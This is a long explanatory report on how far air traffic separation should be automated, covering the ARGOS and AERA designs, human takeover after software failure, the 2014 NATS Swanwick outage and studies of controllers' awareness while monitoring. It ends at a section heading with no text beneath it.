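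The layers work much better if only the Autoresolver fails. TSAFE could go on resolving conflicts at short range while managers stopped new aircraft from entering the sector. At eight miles a minute, an airliner crosses a 120-mile sector in 15 minutes, so most of the traffic would leave within that time. TSAFE would only have to keep aircraft apart until there were few enough for a controller to handle. This would be graceful degradation, provided that the neighbouring sectors could take the departing aircraft and had not lost the same software.

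No air traffic service has tested this. In *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance*, Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues (2016) described a sense that progress towards using any advanced separation system had stalled despite much research. They cite the FAA's Inspector General, who found in 2014 that NextGen still had no definition of how far separation would be automated.

### Maastricht's two paths

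Planners at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, have taken a different approach, starting with the traffic that is easiest to automate. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a set of 2023 slides by Hendrickx, uses a comparison from self-driving cars to describe two ways of reaching full automation.

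Path A gives software more and more tasks in all kinds of traffic. At first people make decisions with the help of tools, but at some point the software makes most of the decisions and people monitor it. Hendrickx, who heads the centre's technical development, says that Path A makes this middle stage inevitable, and that engineers develop it without enough regard for the operators' needs. Path B introduces full automation early in a limited setting, then gradually widens that setting. The aim is to skip the stage in which people mainly monitor.

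Maastricht chose Path B. Software is to take over separation completely in what Hendrickx calls basic scenarios, and to help controllers make and carry out decisions in complex ones. Under full automation, the system would supervise itself with the help of a few engineers. In basic scenarios, this goes further than SESAR JU's level 4, where a person still supervises.

Path B has a clear advantage if controllers must take over, because they keep working the difficult traffic and so stay in practice. But they may know little about the simple traffic the software is handling. Traffic can also stop being simple, for example when thunderstorms block the usual routes. The software therefore has to recognise in good time which situations are simple, and Hendrickx lists this among the system's advanced requirements.

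ARGOS is meant to do all this. EUROCONTROL gives night traffic as an example of when ARGOS could carry out its own solutions. The system's first requirement is that traffic must be free of conflicts, with a margin that grows the further ahead it predicts. Aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 in the prediction for one minute ahead, and 8 in the prediction for eight minutes ahead.

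The margin grows because small errors add up. If one aircraft follows another on the same track at eight miles a minute, the extra 3 miles at eight minutes ahead cover a timing error of just over 20 seconds. The margin would also help a controller who had to take over, because the aircraft would already be on paths that left some room between them. But the margin is horizontal, so it would not protect against the slow climb in the earlier example. For that, ARGOS would need good predictions of climb rates. Hendrickx describes machine-learning models that estimate them from the aircraft type, the airline, the temperature and other data.

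ARGOS must also check whether an aircraft is following its clearance. After sending a new level by data link, the ground system would compare it with the level the crew had selected on board, which the aircraft reports automatically. It would check a new route against the path planned by the aircraft's own computer. These checks could catch a wrong entry before the aircraft changed level or course, and would partly replace the controller's current task of listening to the pilot's readback.

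The 2023 slides show ARGOS as a prototype, in version 2.19. Its developers plan to use the existing certification process but expect legal responsibility to change. According to a liability study for the project, liability would shift from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers, and courts would ask whether a product was defective instead of whether a person was negligent. This weakens the argument that a controller must be able to step in because the controller is held responsible for an accident.

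For night traffic, it may not matter much whether the backup is a person or a machine. If ARGOS failed with five aircraft in a sector, a controller on duty with a working radar display could probably sort them out. Each expansion of ARGOS's scope makes that less likely. Before ARGOS took on traffic that no controller could take back, Maastricht would need an independent second layer that could keep the aircraft apart until the traffic could be thinned out.

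## The view that automation should stop where people can no longer recover

As Maastricht widens ARGOS's scope, its planners will have to decide where to stop. One view is that they should stop at the last point where a controller could still take back the traffic. Its supporters agree that no controller can separate 30 aircraft by hand, so they argue against letting that many into a sector. They expect that people will have to handle the worst failures whatever the designers intend, because the automation and its backups will already have stopped working.

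The view implies two separate limits. Limiting how much the software decides keeps controllers aware of the traffic and their skills practised, and limiting the number of aircraft gives them time to act. ARGOS working alone on light night traffic would break a strict limit on what the software decides but probably not a limit on the number of aircraft.

### Why takeover gets harder as automation improves

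The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic version of the argument in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, usually including taking over when the automation fails.

Bainbridge argued that taking over when automation fails needs more skill than routine control, because something has already gone wrong. But operators who mostly watch get less practice than those who used to run the process by hand. They also start with less information about the process, because they have not been controlling it.

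The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) cites Bainbridge on the irony that the rarer automation failures become, the more likely people are to miss one. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, which is hard to justify to a manager who has not seen a failure in years.

The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transportation department, quotes the engineer Amy Pritchett on the same problem in aircraft. Supervising an autopilot is easier for pilots who are used to flying by hand, she says, but pilots fly by hand less as the systems become more powerful.

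The argument explains why recovery gets harder as automation increases, but not at what level it becomes impossible. A controller might still recover well at a high level of automation if the traffic were light enough.

### AERA and shared control

The FAA faced this problem in the early 1980s with AERA, a plan for software to issue en route clearances while controllers handled exceptions. *Airport and Air Traffic Control System*, a 1982 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, warned that controllers would struggle to run the system manually after a failure unless it had an adequate automated backup. That warning supports adding an automated backup as much as limiting automation.

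The RAND Corporation's *Cost Comparisons of Advanced Air Traffic Management Systems* (Dreyfuss, Boren and colleagues, 1973) found that controller productivity was the greatest source of uncertainty in the cost of a future system, and recommended automated control as soon as it was technically possible. RAND's 1981 report for the FAA, Wesson's *Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control*, instead proposed "shared control". It criticised full en route automation for making the whole service depend on one complex computer system.

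Under shared control, the controller would stay in charge of the traffic and use separate aids. The FAA could introduce each aid separately, and a controller could work without it. If an aid that predicted conflicts failed, for example, the controller would lose one kind of help but would still know the traffic.

Neither design got a full trial. Congress cancelled AERA's parent programme in 1994, according to *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* by Nelson (2024), who worked on its cost-benefit analysis. Domogala writes in *Back To The Future* that the planners of AERA's most automated phase had forgotten contingency arrangements and would have needed staffed backup facilities. Paying controllers to stand by would have reduced the labour savings that justified the project.

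### The margin between time available and time needed

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, gave the most careful account of where automation should stop. At the FAA's request, it set up a panel to study the human factors of automation. According to the Council's summary, the panel's central premise was that public safety requires a system in which controllers can step in when software fails, or even take over completely.

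The panel compared the time a controller team needs to recover from a failure with the time it has. Automation can affect both:

- It can increase the time needed. Controllers who no longer do a task lose some skill at it, and they may know less about the current traffic. The panel assumed that a less skilled controller with less awareness would respond more slowly.
- It can reduce the time available. If planners use the software to fit in more aircraft, the aircraft are closer together, so there is less time before two of them meet. There are also fewer safe ways to move them, and in the extreme case there are none.

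Safety after a failure depends on how much more time controllers have to recover than they need. As automation increases, the time available may fall while the time needed rises, and recovery fails once the time needed exceeds the time available. The panel drew curves of these two times without data, to illustrate the argument, so the curves do not show the number of aircraft beyond which controllers could no longer recover.

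Automation does not inevitably make traffic denser or controllers less aware of it. Software that spreads traffic more evenly can raise capacity without making any one place denser. A display that projects flight paths can improve a controller's awareness, and a lower workload can leave more attention for the traffic. Automation that only improved the controller's information could therefore widen the margin for recovery.

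The panel also warned policymakers to be careful about which response time they use. Suppose two aircraft will lose separation 120 seconds after the software stops. The median controller takes 80 seconds to get one of the aircraft turning, but the slowest 5% need at least 150 seconds. A planner who uses the median would calculate a margin of 40 seconds, even though one controller in 20 would be at least 30 seconds too late.

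### How far the panel would let software go

The panel used a ten-step scale to describe how far a decision is automated. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help, and at the highest, it decides everything and ignores the person. For risky decisions, the panel set the usual limit at the fourth step, where the computer suggests a single option.

| Kind of task | Example | Recommended automation |
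|---|---|---|
| Gathering and presenting information | Calculating how soon two aircraft will meet | High |
| Decisions with little uncertainty or risk | Handing an aircraft to the next sector | High |
| Decisions with more uncertainty and risk | Sending a clearance to an aircraft | Software suggests one option, and the controller carries it out by hand or voice |

The panel wanted controllers to carry out the suggestion themselves because that would encourage them to check it first. This is close to level 2 in SESAR JU's roadmap and well short of level 4.

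The National Research Council would still allow more automation if the design prevents the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and if people can still recover from a failure. The Council also suggests that controllers should then be able to adjust how much the software does.

The limit may also move as technology improves. The panel considered clearances uncertain partly because a pilot might be unable to follow an instruction or might follow it incorrectly. ARGOS's planned checks on what the crew has entered would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not improve the controller's awareness. Clearances could therefore become safer to automate while taking over remained just as difficult.

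Keeping automation below the limit does not fully protect controllers' skills. The panel recognised that controllers who relied on suggested solutions might get worse at solving conflicts themselves. A controller who approves 200 good suggestions has technically made every decision, but may have had little practice in finding solutions.

### Recovery procedures and failure analysis

Nobody knew how wide the margin was, so the panel asked for studies of how quickly and accurately people respond to improbable emergencies, and how skill affects the response. Participants in an experiment usually know that something may go wrong, so researchers would also have to compare their response times with those of controllers who expect an ordinary shift. The panel wanted the studies to use a particular system and its actual recovery procedures, since results for one design might not apply to another.

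The panel also asked engineers to trace how failures could arise and combine, especially where two people or systems that must work together receive contradictory information. For example, a controller's display might show an aircraft level at 34,000 feet while the separation software records it as still climbing, and each could look normal by itself. The panel wanted human-factors specialists to have access to a research simulator and to help develop and test the procedures for recovering from such failures.

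The panel was wary of the reliability figures that such analyses produce. Estimates for very rare events have wide margins of error, and both human error and software failure are hard to quantify. Analysts also leave out events they did not think of, such as the panel's example of a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a digger. These objections also apply to Thipphavong's collision estimates, although the panel saw value in varying the inputs to find out which ones matter.

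The panel recommended that recovery not depend on skills that are likely to fade. This is difficult to reconcile with human takeover, because controllers' skill at separating aircraft by hand is likely to fade if software normally does it. A designer could limit automation so that controllers still do this work every day. Otherwise, the backup would have to rely on something other than that skill, such as a second program or a simple procedure for emptying the sector.

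The panel also wanted routes to stay fairly constant. Controllers know where traffic in their sector usually crosses, which helps them after a failure. Software that gave every flight its own best path would save fuel but leave controllers with an unfamiliar pattern. The panel therefore accepted more direct routes but wanted them kept in a fixed list rather than changed for each flight.

### The dilemma of when to step in

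All this assumes that controllers know when to take over. They would know if the system crashed, but if its problems built up gradually, they would have to judge whether it could still manage the traffic.

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined how controllers would judge whether to step in under proposed rules for "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep a safe distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. No such system existed, so the researchers staged incidents that could happen in one and asked working professionals to solve them.

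Four controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot took part in the session the paper describes. They studied mock pages from future handbooks, then gathered around a static picture of a radar display that they could draw on. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. Its altitude reports had also stopped, just after it reported starting a climb.

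The group could not determine how high the aircraft was or where it would go. Some expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport, but the destination in its flight plan was its home base. One controller suggested asking the airline whether its engine data showed a climb, but another thought this would take a lot of coordination.

They then considered what to do about the incoming rush-hour traffic:

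- Taking control of every incoming aircraft would be "a mad scramble", one controller said, and might space the traffic twice as far apart as necessary.
- Asking pilots to announce each manoeuvre would flood a busy controller with messages.
- Taking control of only the leading aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed together, which could make things worse.
- Warning pilots about the silent aircraft would be of little use if nobody knew what it was going to do.

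The controllers did not agree on any of these. In the end, one asked whether they had to do anything, and another said that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the aircraft on their own collision avoidance displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention determines what kind is possible. Early on, the controller does not know which aircraft will be affected and has to restrict many. This is hard to justify because it adds work and delay, and pilots who see no problem may object. A controller who waits can see which aircraft are in danger but has time to give detailed instructions to only a few.

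Experience may not teach controllers when to step in, because a controller who steps in early never finds out whether the problem would have resolved itself. Dekker and Woods expected controllers to wait longer and longer until a close call made them step in earlier again. They also thought an automatic alarm would only shift the difficulty to choosing its threshold, which would usually be too low or too high. Instead, they wanted software to continuously show the supervisor how hard it was working to control the situation and why.

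This was a small exploratory study. Its static display had no time limit, so the participants had more time than real controllers would, but they could not watch what the aircraft did. Some of the difficulty came from free flight. Under ground-based automation, the aircraft would already be following clearances, so a controller would not have to take authority back from pilots.

Timing would remain a problem for any system that degrades slowly. A level 4 system that hands traffic back as it nears the edge of its scope needs a threshold for doing so. If it hands over too readily, controllers will spend their time taking back traffic that the software could have handled, but if it waits too long, they will get the traffic at its most difficult.

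### The controllers' position

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has long taken a position close to the panel's. Its policy is that automated systems must be fail-safe and the controller must remain the key element of the system, with overall control. It also calls for safeguards to keep controllers active rather than passive users of automation.

That policy fits poorly with a job that consists mainly of watching, but it does not specify how many aircraft a controller should be able to take back. Like any profession, controllers have an interest in keeping their role, but they are also the people who would have to take over if the automation failed.

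Chris Clark expressed a similar view when he was EUROCONTROL's head of human resources. He told FlightGlobal that controllers would keep an executive role, not just a monitoring one, for the foreseeable future. SESAR JU's safeguarder role would be much closer to monitoring.

### What the limit would cost

The main objection is that a limit set for rare failures would sacrifice capacity and fuel savings every day. The Office of Technology Assessment reported early estimates that AERA could double the number of aircraft each en route controller handled and cut domestic airlines' fuel use by about 3%. Planners could not easily get the same capacity by adding controllers and making sectors smaller. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the panel's first report, ruled that out as a general answer to traffic growth.

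The limit might also lead to deaths. According to the 1982 report, controllers' mistakes, such as inattention, forgetting or poor coordination, caused about 60% of the cases in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed. Software is not prone to these lapses, so it could prevent many of these errors when it works. A rule that kept controllers in charge so that they could handle a rare failure might therefore allow more accidents than it prevented.

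Defenders can reply that much of this benefit is available below the limit. Software can check a controller's clearance and warn of a conflict without issuing clearances itself. It can also plan across many sectors. In Stuff's article *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), one controller said an AI agent could look at a flight's whole path and make small early changes with large effects. A person could still approve those changes. According to Stuff, NATS intends to keep people in the loop for the foreseeable future, although AI will probably play a larger role as traffic increases.

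The reply is stronger on safety than on capacity. If a controller has to approve every clearance, the number of aircraft a sector can handle still depends on how quickly the controller works. Defenders have to accept some loss of capacity and argue that it is justified because a controller's mistake usually endangers two aircraft, whereas a software failure can affect every aircraft in a sector at once.

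A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. The expected number of collisions is the number on ordinary days plus the number of software failures multiplied by the chance that a failure leads to a collision. With invented figures for 100 million flights, it might look like this:

- With the limit: 1.0 + (10 failures × 1%) = 1.1 collisions
- Without the limit: 0.4 + (10 failures × 5%) = 0.9 collisions

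Here, removing the limit is safer even though each failure is five times as dangerous, because the software prevents more collisions on ordinary days than the failures cause. But if the chance of a collision after a failure without the limit were 10% instead of 5%, the second total would be 1.4 and the limit would be safer. At 7%, the two options would be equally safe.

The choice depends on how many collisions the extra automation prevents when it works, how often it fails in busy traffic, and how often people or backup systems recover in time. Simulations and operating records can help estimate the number of collisions prevented. The failure rate is harder to estimate before a system has been in service for years, and the recovery rate depends on the margin that the panel wanted researchers to measure. The choice also depends on whether there is a second layer such as TSAFE, which would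 leave controllers less traffic to recover.

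## How automation fails and how traffic would be handed over

Whether a controller can take traffic back depends on what has failed, and supporters of the three views tend to have different failures in mind. People who trust the human fallback rely mostly on cases where equipment failed while controllers were already managing the traffic themselves. The collision calculations behind layered automation cover faults in one aircraft or one program. People who want automation to stop early worry that the main system and its backups will fail together.

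### Six kinds of failure

The table separates six kinds of failure. The last column shows how long aircraft would stay apart if nobody gave any more instructions.

| Failure | Who notices | What survives | How long traffic stays safe untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total stop, such as a crash of the separation software | Everyone, through an alarm | Usually radar, radio and flight plans, but not what the software meant to do next | Until the first pair that needed another instruction, perhaps a few minutes |
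| Loss of some functions | Monitoring software, or a controller who misses the output | The remaining functions | Minutes if the part that sends clearances fails, much longer if only long-range planning does |
| Loss of radar or communications | Controllers and engineers, usually quickly | Without radar, the last known positions and pilots' reports; without radio, a picture that nobody can act on | About as long as after a total stop |
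| Traffic leaving the operational scope, for example in a storm | The software, if it can recognise its limits; otherwise the controller | Everything, including the software | As long as the software can still cope |
| Trouble with one aircraft | The pilots, or software that compares the flight with its plan | Everything except contact with that aircraft or reliable data about it | Until it meets its nearest neighbour |
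| Silent error, such as a wrong position or a faulty calculation | Possibly nobody until two aircraft are close | Everything seems to work, but some of the information is false | Unknown, because nobody knows that time is running out |

A silent error is the hardest to recover from because the controller has no reason to take over. Engineers can turn some silent errors into announced stops by making a program shut down when it detects an error. NATS used this approach at its Swanwick centre, where a server supplied flight data to the controllers of high-level traffic over England and Wales. If the server and the workstations became inconsistent, controllers might see wrong data, so the server was designed to stop and let a second one take over.

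On 12 December 2014, both servers stopped. Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues traced the failure to a software mistake dating from the 1990s (*NATS System Failure 12 December 2014*, 2015). The system could hold 193 controller and supervisor roles, but one check used a limit of 151. NATS had added military roles the day before, which brought the number in use to 153. Then a controller accidentally selected an unneeded viewing mode, which triggered the check and stopped the first server. The workstation sent the same command to the second server, which failed in the same way.

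The shutdown disrupted hundreds of flights, but controllers knew at once that something was wrong. Designers have to choose how readily a program should stop when it may be in error. Stopping more readily means fewer silent errors, but controllers have to take over suddenly more often. A backup computer gives little protection against bad input. In August 2023, one incorrectly formatted flight plan caused another major NATS failure, although the backup was supposed to take over seamlessly, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*.

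### The state in which software leaves the traffic

If the software stops suddenly, the time controllers have to take over depends largely on the last clearances it gave. The NATS course teaches ensured separation using the example of a climb that stops 1,000 feet below the conflicting aircraft, according to Carvell and colleagues.

The earlier crossing example shows how much time this can give a controller. With the straight climb to 37,000 feet, a slow aircraft lost separation less than five minutes after the clearance. If the software clears it only to 34,000 feet and then fails, that pair never loses separation. The controller then has until the aircraft meets other traffic at 34,000 feet or reaches the sector boundary 3,000 feet below the agreed level. In a 120-mile sector, the boundary could be up to 15 minutes away, so the controller could deal with a more urgent pair first.

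Software that searches for the most efficient paths may leave controllers much less time to take over. Carvell and colleagues found that Falcon, the agent that used optimisation, was more likely to seek highly optimised paths than orderly, repeatable ones. A program that can correct a climb every few seconds has little need to stop it early. If the program crashes while ten pairs of aircraft in a sector depend on later corrections, the controller has a separate deadline for keeping each pair apart.

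Cautious restrictions on flights make aircraft burn more fuel, though. *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981), the FAA's description of its plan for automated en route control, gives an extreme example. Flights from New York to Washington had to stay at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, partly so that departures from Kennedy airport could cross above them. At that height, the Washington flights burned 7 to 8% more fuel than they would have at 24,000 to 26,000 feet. On one restricted airway in the north-east, lifting the restriction would have produced a potential conflict only 1% of the time.

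### AERA's backup clearances

The FAA wanted AERA to make most restrictions of this kind unnecessary. Software would project flights 10 to 30 minutes ahead across several sectors, resolve the conflicts it found and send the clearances. Controllers could intervene whenever they wanted.

Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, planned to introduce AERA in six steps. In the first, the software would only predict conflicts and other problems. By the fifth, it would send its preferred solution unless the controller vetoed it, and in the last, AERA 3, it would handle routine traffic alone. They warned that full automation might never be achieved.

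Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis required that no failure endanger an aircraft or leave a controller unable to do the job. They thought total failures of a centre could be kept to fewer than one every 20 years, each lasting no more than an hour. They did not plan for two neighbouring centres failing together because they considered it too unlikely to justify the cost.

The most severe failure they did plan for was the loss of a whole centre, including its radar, radio and flight data. They didn't expect controllers to bring the traffic under control in the first few minutes, because both the failed centre and its neighbours would be in too much confusion. Instead, AERA would continually calculate a backup clearance for every aircraft and store it outside the centre, at radar and radio sites or in neighbouring facilities. When the centre failed, equipment there would send the clearances automatically.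 Each aircraft would get one of three instructions:

- If its current route led safely into airspace that was still working, it would continue.
- If it might conflict with other traffic further along, it would circle where it was, in a holding pattern that did not overlap anyone else's.
- If there was no room to hold there, it would fly to a place where it could.

A preliminary analysis suggested that about half the aircraft could fly out of the airspace, and that no more than 5 to 12% would have to travel far to a holding area. With 40 aircraft in the airspace, about 20 would leave, 2 to 5 would fly to a distant hold, and the other 15 to 18 would hold close to where they were. The system would also stop new aircraft from entering. Controllers at a neighbouring facility could then use the list of backup clearances to move the holding aircraft out one by one, without radar if necessary. They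 would have some time, since aircraft normally carried at least 45 minutes' reserve fuel.

AERA could direct aircraft along efficient paths while always keeping a safer set of instructions in reserve. For the straight climb, the reserve instruction might be to level off at 34,000 feet. Once the aircraft had passed that level, the software would have to replace that instruction with another, such as a turn, so the backup clearances would have to be very recent. They could still be sent if every computer in the centre had stopped, because they would already exist, whereas TSAFE would work out new instructions after the main program failed.

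The plan handled less drastic failures in other ways:

- If AERA failed but the centre kept its radar and radios, the backup clearances would still go out. Controllers at the same centre would then take over aircraft gradually, becoming responsible for each action as they took it. Sectors at the edge would send traffic out before accepting more from the middle. Traffic would stay light, partly because the centre would only have enough staff to work with AERA.
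- If radio or radar failed in part of the airspace, the aircraft there would get their backup clearances and no more traffic would enter. After a radio failure, this would give staff time to set up emergency communications. After a radar failure, controllers would clear the area using pilots' position reports.
- If one function failed, a controller would fill in for it. If AERA could no longer decide when to carry out its plans, for example, it would display the decisions for the controller to make, provided that traffic was light.
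- If one aircraft was in trouble, the controller would fix its path in the system, with extra space around it if necessary, and AERA would replan the other flights.
- If a storm or airport closure upset the plans for many flights, AERA would replan them all. In one calculation, an airport that accepted 60 aircraft an hour suddenly closed. Replanning the affected flights in an average of five minutes needed only about 11% more computing capacity. If AERA could not cope, it would follow preset procedures to reduce traffic to a level that the available staff could handle.

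To detect silent errors, the plan called for separate processors to repeat important calculations and for the system to compare its aircraft tracks with independent ones. Backup clearances would be useful only after a person or a program had declared a failure. AERA would also have calculated these clearances itself, so a wrong aircraft position could have made them wrong too.

Denser traffic would also be a problem. Holding patterns take up space, so with two or three times the traffic, more aircraft might have to fly to a distant hold. Neighbouring centres would need room for half the failed centre's traffic, which they might not have if they were using automation to run close to their own limits.

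### Why AERA ended

AERA needed new computers, which the FAA planned to buy through its Advanced Automation System programme. The FAA had promised that modernisation would reduce its own costs. Nelson, then at MITRE, the non-profit that developed AERA, recalls finding that it would not, partly because the new workstations had larger displays and more processors to maintain. Airlines and other users would have gained more than the programme cost, but those gains would not have appeared in the FAA's budget.

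In 1987, Nelson and his colleagues predicted that buying the system would cost much more than the FAA had budgeted. The official estimate had risen to about their figure by around 1994, when Congress cancelled the programme. Nelson thinks the rising cost was the apparent reason, but former colleagues still disagree about what went wrong.

By 2011, Nelson knew of only one part of AERA in use, a version of the tool that checks flight plans for conflicts. MITRE's research on the person who would manage the automated system had also made little progress. Klein's *The Human Air Traffic Management Role in a Highly Automated Air Traffic* offered hypotheses about that person's tasks and proposed ways to study them. The programme ended mainly over money, before AERA 3 controlled any real traffic, so its cancellation is not evidence that the recovery plan would have failed.

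### A takeover from alarm to reopening

The 2014 failure at Swanwick shows how long the stages of recovery can take, even for controllers who had been separating the traffic themselves.

The alarm appeared on their workstations at 14:44. It was correct, but supervisors were unsure which system had failed and thought that a larger, national system might have to shut down too. Until engineers established at 15:22 that the larger system was working, supervisors did not reroute some flights around the affected airspace and imposed tighter restrictions than their checklists required. After a crash of separation software, controllers would similarly need to know quickly which information they could still trust.

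Staff began stopping departures while they were still looking for the cause. Four minutes after the alarm, a controller at Gatwick got a call to stop departures. All London departures had stopped by 14:55, and European departures due to cross the affected airspace were stopped from 15:00. But aircraft already in the air kept arriving. A controller who takes over a full sector must therefore expect more traffic for a while, unless neighbouring sectors can hold it or send it elsewhere.

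Next, the controller has to rebuild the traffic picture. At Swanwick, controllers could keep using their existing flight data for up to an hour as it went out of date, and they agreed handovers with other sectors by voice. A controller taking over from separation software would also need to find out which clearances it had issued to each aircraft, because radar does not show them. A record of the last clearances would help, if it survived the software failure, and so would the levels crews had selected on board.

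The controller can then rank the conflicts by how soon they need action, and the closest aircraft may not be the most urgent. Two aircraft flying in the same direction at the same speed can stay eight miles apart for a long time. Two flying straight at each other at the same level, 60 miles apart and closing at 16 miles a minute, will be within 5 miles of each other in less than three and a half minutes. A controller who starts with the closer pair could run out of time for the other.

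The first clearances should be simple and should not need rechecking soon, because the controller will be attending to other aircraft. Stopping a climb at a safe level meets both conditions. If the controller has to use voice, the radio frequency also limits how quickly clearances can be issued. If each instruction and the pilot's reply take 15 seconds, 12 clearances take three minutes, even if nobody asks for a repeat.

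Sectors reopen gradually. The Swanwick computer was back in use after about an hour, and staff watched it for ten minutes before letting traffic build up. At first, they allowed one departure every five minutes on some routes and limited sectors to 75% of their capacity. Engineers also told controllers not to split busy sectors, in case that caused another failure. This restriction lasted until 17:20, and the last limit on traffic ended at 20:30, nearly six hours after the alarm.

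Walmsley and colleagues found no evidence that any aircraft had come too close together. Several experienced controllers and technical experts happened to be in the building at Swanwick and came when called, but a smaller centre might not have such help. NATS estimated that the disruption affected up to 230,000 passengers.

Nobody can write a separate procedure for every possible failure. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, acknowledged in *Contingency Preparedness* (2025) that some states may be unable to write exact procedures for each situation. The International Civil Aviation Organization is to develop guidance with states and industry. Until then, a centre can practise the general sequence and use exercises such as EUROCONTROL's recovery tool to think through particular failures.

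### Asking the controller before the limit

Controllers may not need to take over fully when traffic is leaving the software's operational scope. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, propose that the software request help with one decision and keep handling the rest. Controllers would learn when and how such requests come, making the automation's limits more predictable.

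In one example, the software finds that SAS123 and KLM456 will come too close to each other. Turning SAS123 slightly right is the most efficient solution, but it would take the aircraft 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. The controller could ask the neighbouring sector for permission, but the software cannot. A left turn would also work, although it is longer.

Nylin and colleagues want the software to request permission for flight SAS123 to fly closer to the boundary, and to report that it has detected no conflicting traffic on the other side. If the software instead prompted the controller to choose between a left and a right turn, the controller would have to study the traffic to understand the choice. Permission to fly closer to the boundary is a matter of rules and priorities, which Nylin and colleagues expect to be the controller's main work in a highly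 automated system.

To decide when to ask the controller, the software works out the latest moment at which it can use an answer, then subtracts a fixed minimum time for the controller to think. This gives the latest time for asking. There is also an earliest time, because predictions too far ahead are unreliable. Between these limits, the software looks for a moment when the controller is not busy, perhaps by tracking eye movements and use of the workstation. If there is no good moment, or the controller does not answer, SAS123 turns left and flies a few extra miles.

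If a controller misses a question, traffic becomes less efficient but stays safe, because the software always has a safe alternative. The proposal therefore does not cover emergencies, which Nylin and colleagues leave to alarms and backup systems. It could even make a sudden software crash harder to handle. Nylin and colleagues count it as an advantage that controllers would not have to monitor the automation, but a controller who has been working on priorities for an hour may know little about individual aircraft.

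Nylin and colleagues have not shown that controllers perform better with this method. No such software existed, so they ran the example in a real-time simulator with scripted aircraft movements and used the result to analyse the sequence of decisions. A proper test would have to measure whether controllers answered in time and understood the traffic better, and include cases in which the software failed to detect that it had reached a limit.

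### Maastricht's fallback workstation

Maastricht's controllers already have a fallback system, and in 2023 the centre chose Frequentis to supply new workstations for it. According to ATC Network's *FREQUENTIS to ensure greater airspace safety and capacity for EUROCONTROL MUAC fallback*, the new workstations will mirror the main ones and connect to a separate fallback system for flight data. The screens will resemble the normal ones, so controllers should find information where they expect it and will need less extra training.

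John Santurbano, the centre's director, said the system would maintain safety and capacity even in emergencies. That is a demanding aim for a centre that handled about 5,600 flights a day in the summer of 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). It is more realistic while controllers separate the aircraft themselves, because they already know the traffic when they move to the fallback screens and can continue with the same work.

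The new workstations would help much less if ARGOS stopped while it was separating the traffic. The main screens might still be working, and a second set would not give controllers knowledge of the traffic or recent practice, or let them handle more aircraft by hand.

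## Experiments on controllers who take over after monitoring

When separation software fails, the controller supervising it first has to notice the failure, unless an alarm sounds. The controller then has to keep apart the first two aircraft that would otherwise come too close, and afterwards run the whole sector manually until managers reduce the traffic. Time spent monitoring could weaken one of these abilities but not the others. For example, a controller might spot a conflict late but solve it well, then lose track of a third aircraft ten minutes later.

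The obvious experiment would give two groups of professional controllers the same traffic. One group would separate the aircraft by hand for an hour or two while the other watched software do it. The software would then stop without warning, and both groups would work the traffic by hand. Any difference in how well they did would be due to the monitoring. Researchers have run parts of this experiment since the 1990s, but apparently never all of it. Most have measured what people know or notice while monitoring, which is easier to test than how they cope afterwards.

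### What controllers know after half an hour of watching

In the 1990s, American planners expected free flight to turn controllers into monitors. At the FAA's technical center in New Jersey, Willems and Truitt tested how this would affect controllers' awareness of their traffic (*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, 1999).

Sixteen fully qualified controllers from 12 en route centers took part. They learned a fictional high-altitude sector in four practice runs, then worked four 30-minute runs. They controlled the traffic as usual in two of these and only monitored it in the other two. The monitoring runs replayed traffic that an expert had already controlled. Traffic was light in some runs, with an aircraft entering the sector about every two minutes, and busy in others, with one entering about every minute.

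Six times per run, a researcher phoned the controller and asked a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher or which would reach a certain point first. Controllers could look at the screen, so the experiment measured how quickly they found the answer. When they were monitoring busy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the current situation as in any of the other three conditions. In light traffic, monitoring made no measurable difference to how quickly they answered. It also made no measurable difference for questions about where aircraft would be later, at either traffic level.

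Controllers had time to spare when they were monitoring. In busy traffic, they picked up the phone sooner than when they were controlling, but then took longer to answer the question they were asked. An eye tracker showed that their glances at objects on the radar display were also shorter, which Willems and Truitt take as a sign that they were thinking less about each object. At the end of every run, the controllers matched aircraft labels to aircraft from memory, and they got more right after controlling than after monitoring.

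The controllers did not notice the difference themselves. In questionnaires, they rated their awareness about as highly after monitoring as after controlling. If a system asked supervisors whether they were ready to take over, some might therefore sincerely say yes when they were not ready.

One explanation comes from memory research, which has found that people remember what they do themselves better than what somebody else does for them. But Willems and Truitt also cite experiments in which controllers had less work to do with paper flight strips and kept track of the traffic as well as before, or better. Removing work is apparently not harmful in itself, but it probably matters a great deal which work the software removes. Writing on a strip is a chore, whereas choosing a clearance forces the controller to think about where both aircraft are going.

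This experiment included no failure and no takeover. It may also exaggerate how much a supervisor would lose, because a supervisor who expects to get the traffic back has more reason to keep a plan in mind than these monitors, whose plans no pilot would follow. Still, the same center got a similar result with software support. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, also tested 16 professionals and found that their awareness fell as the automation did more.

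### How late a monitor notices a conflict

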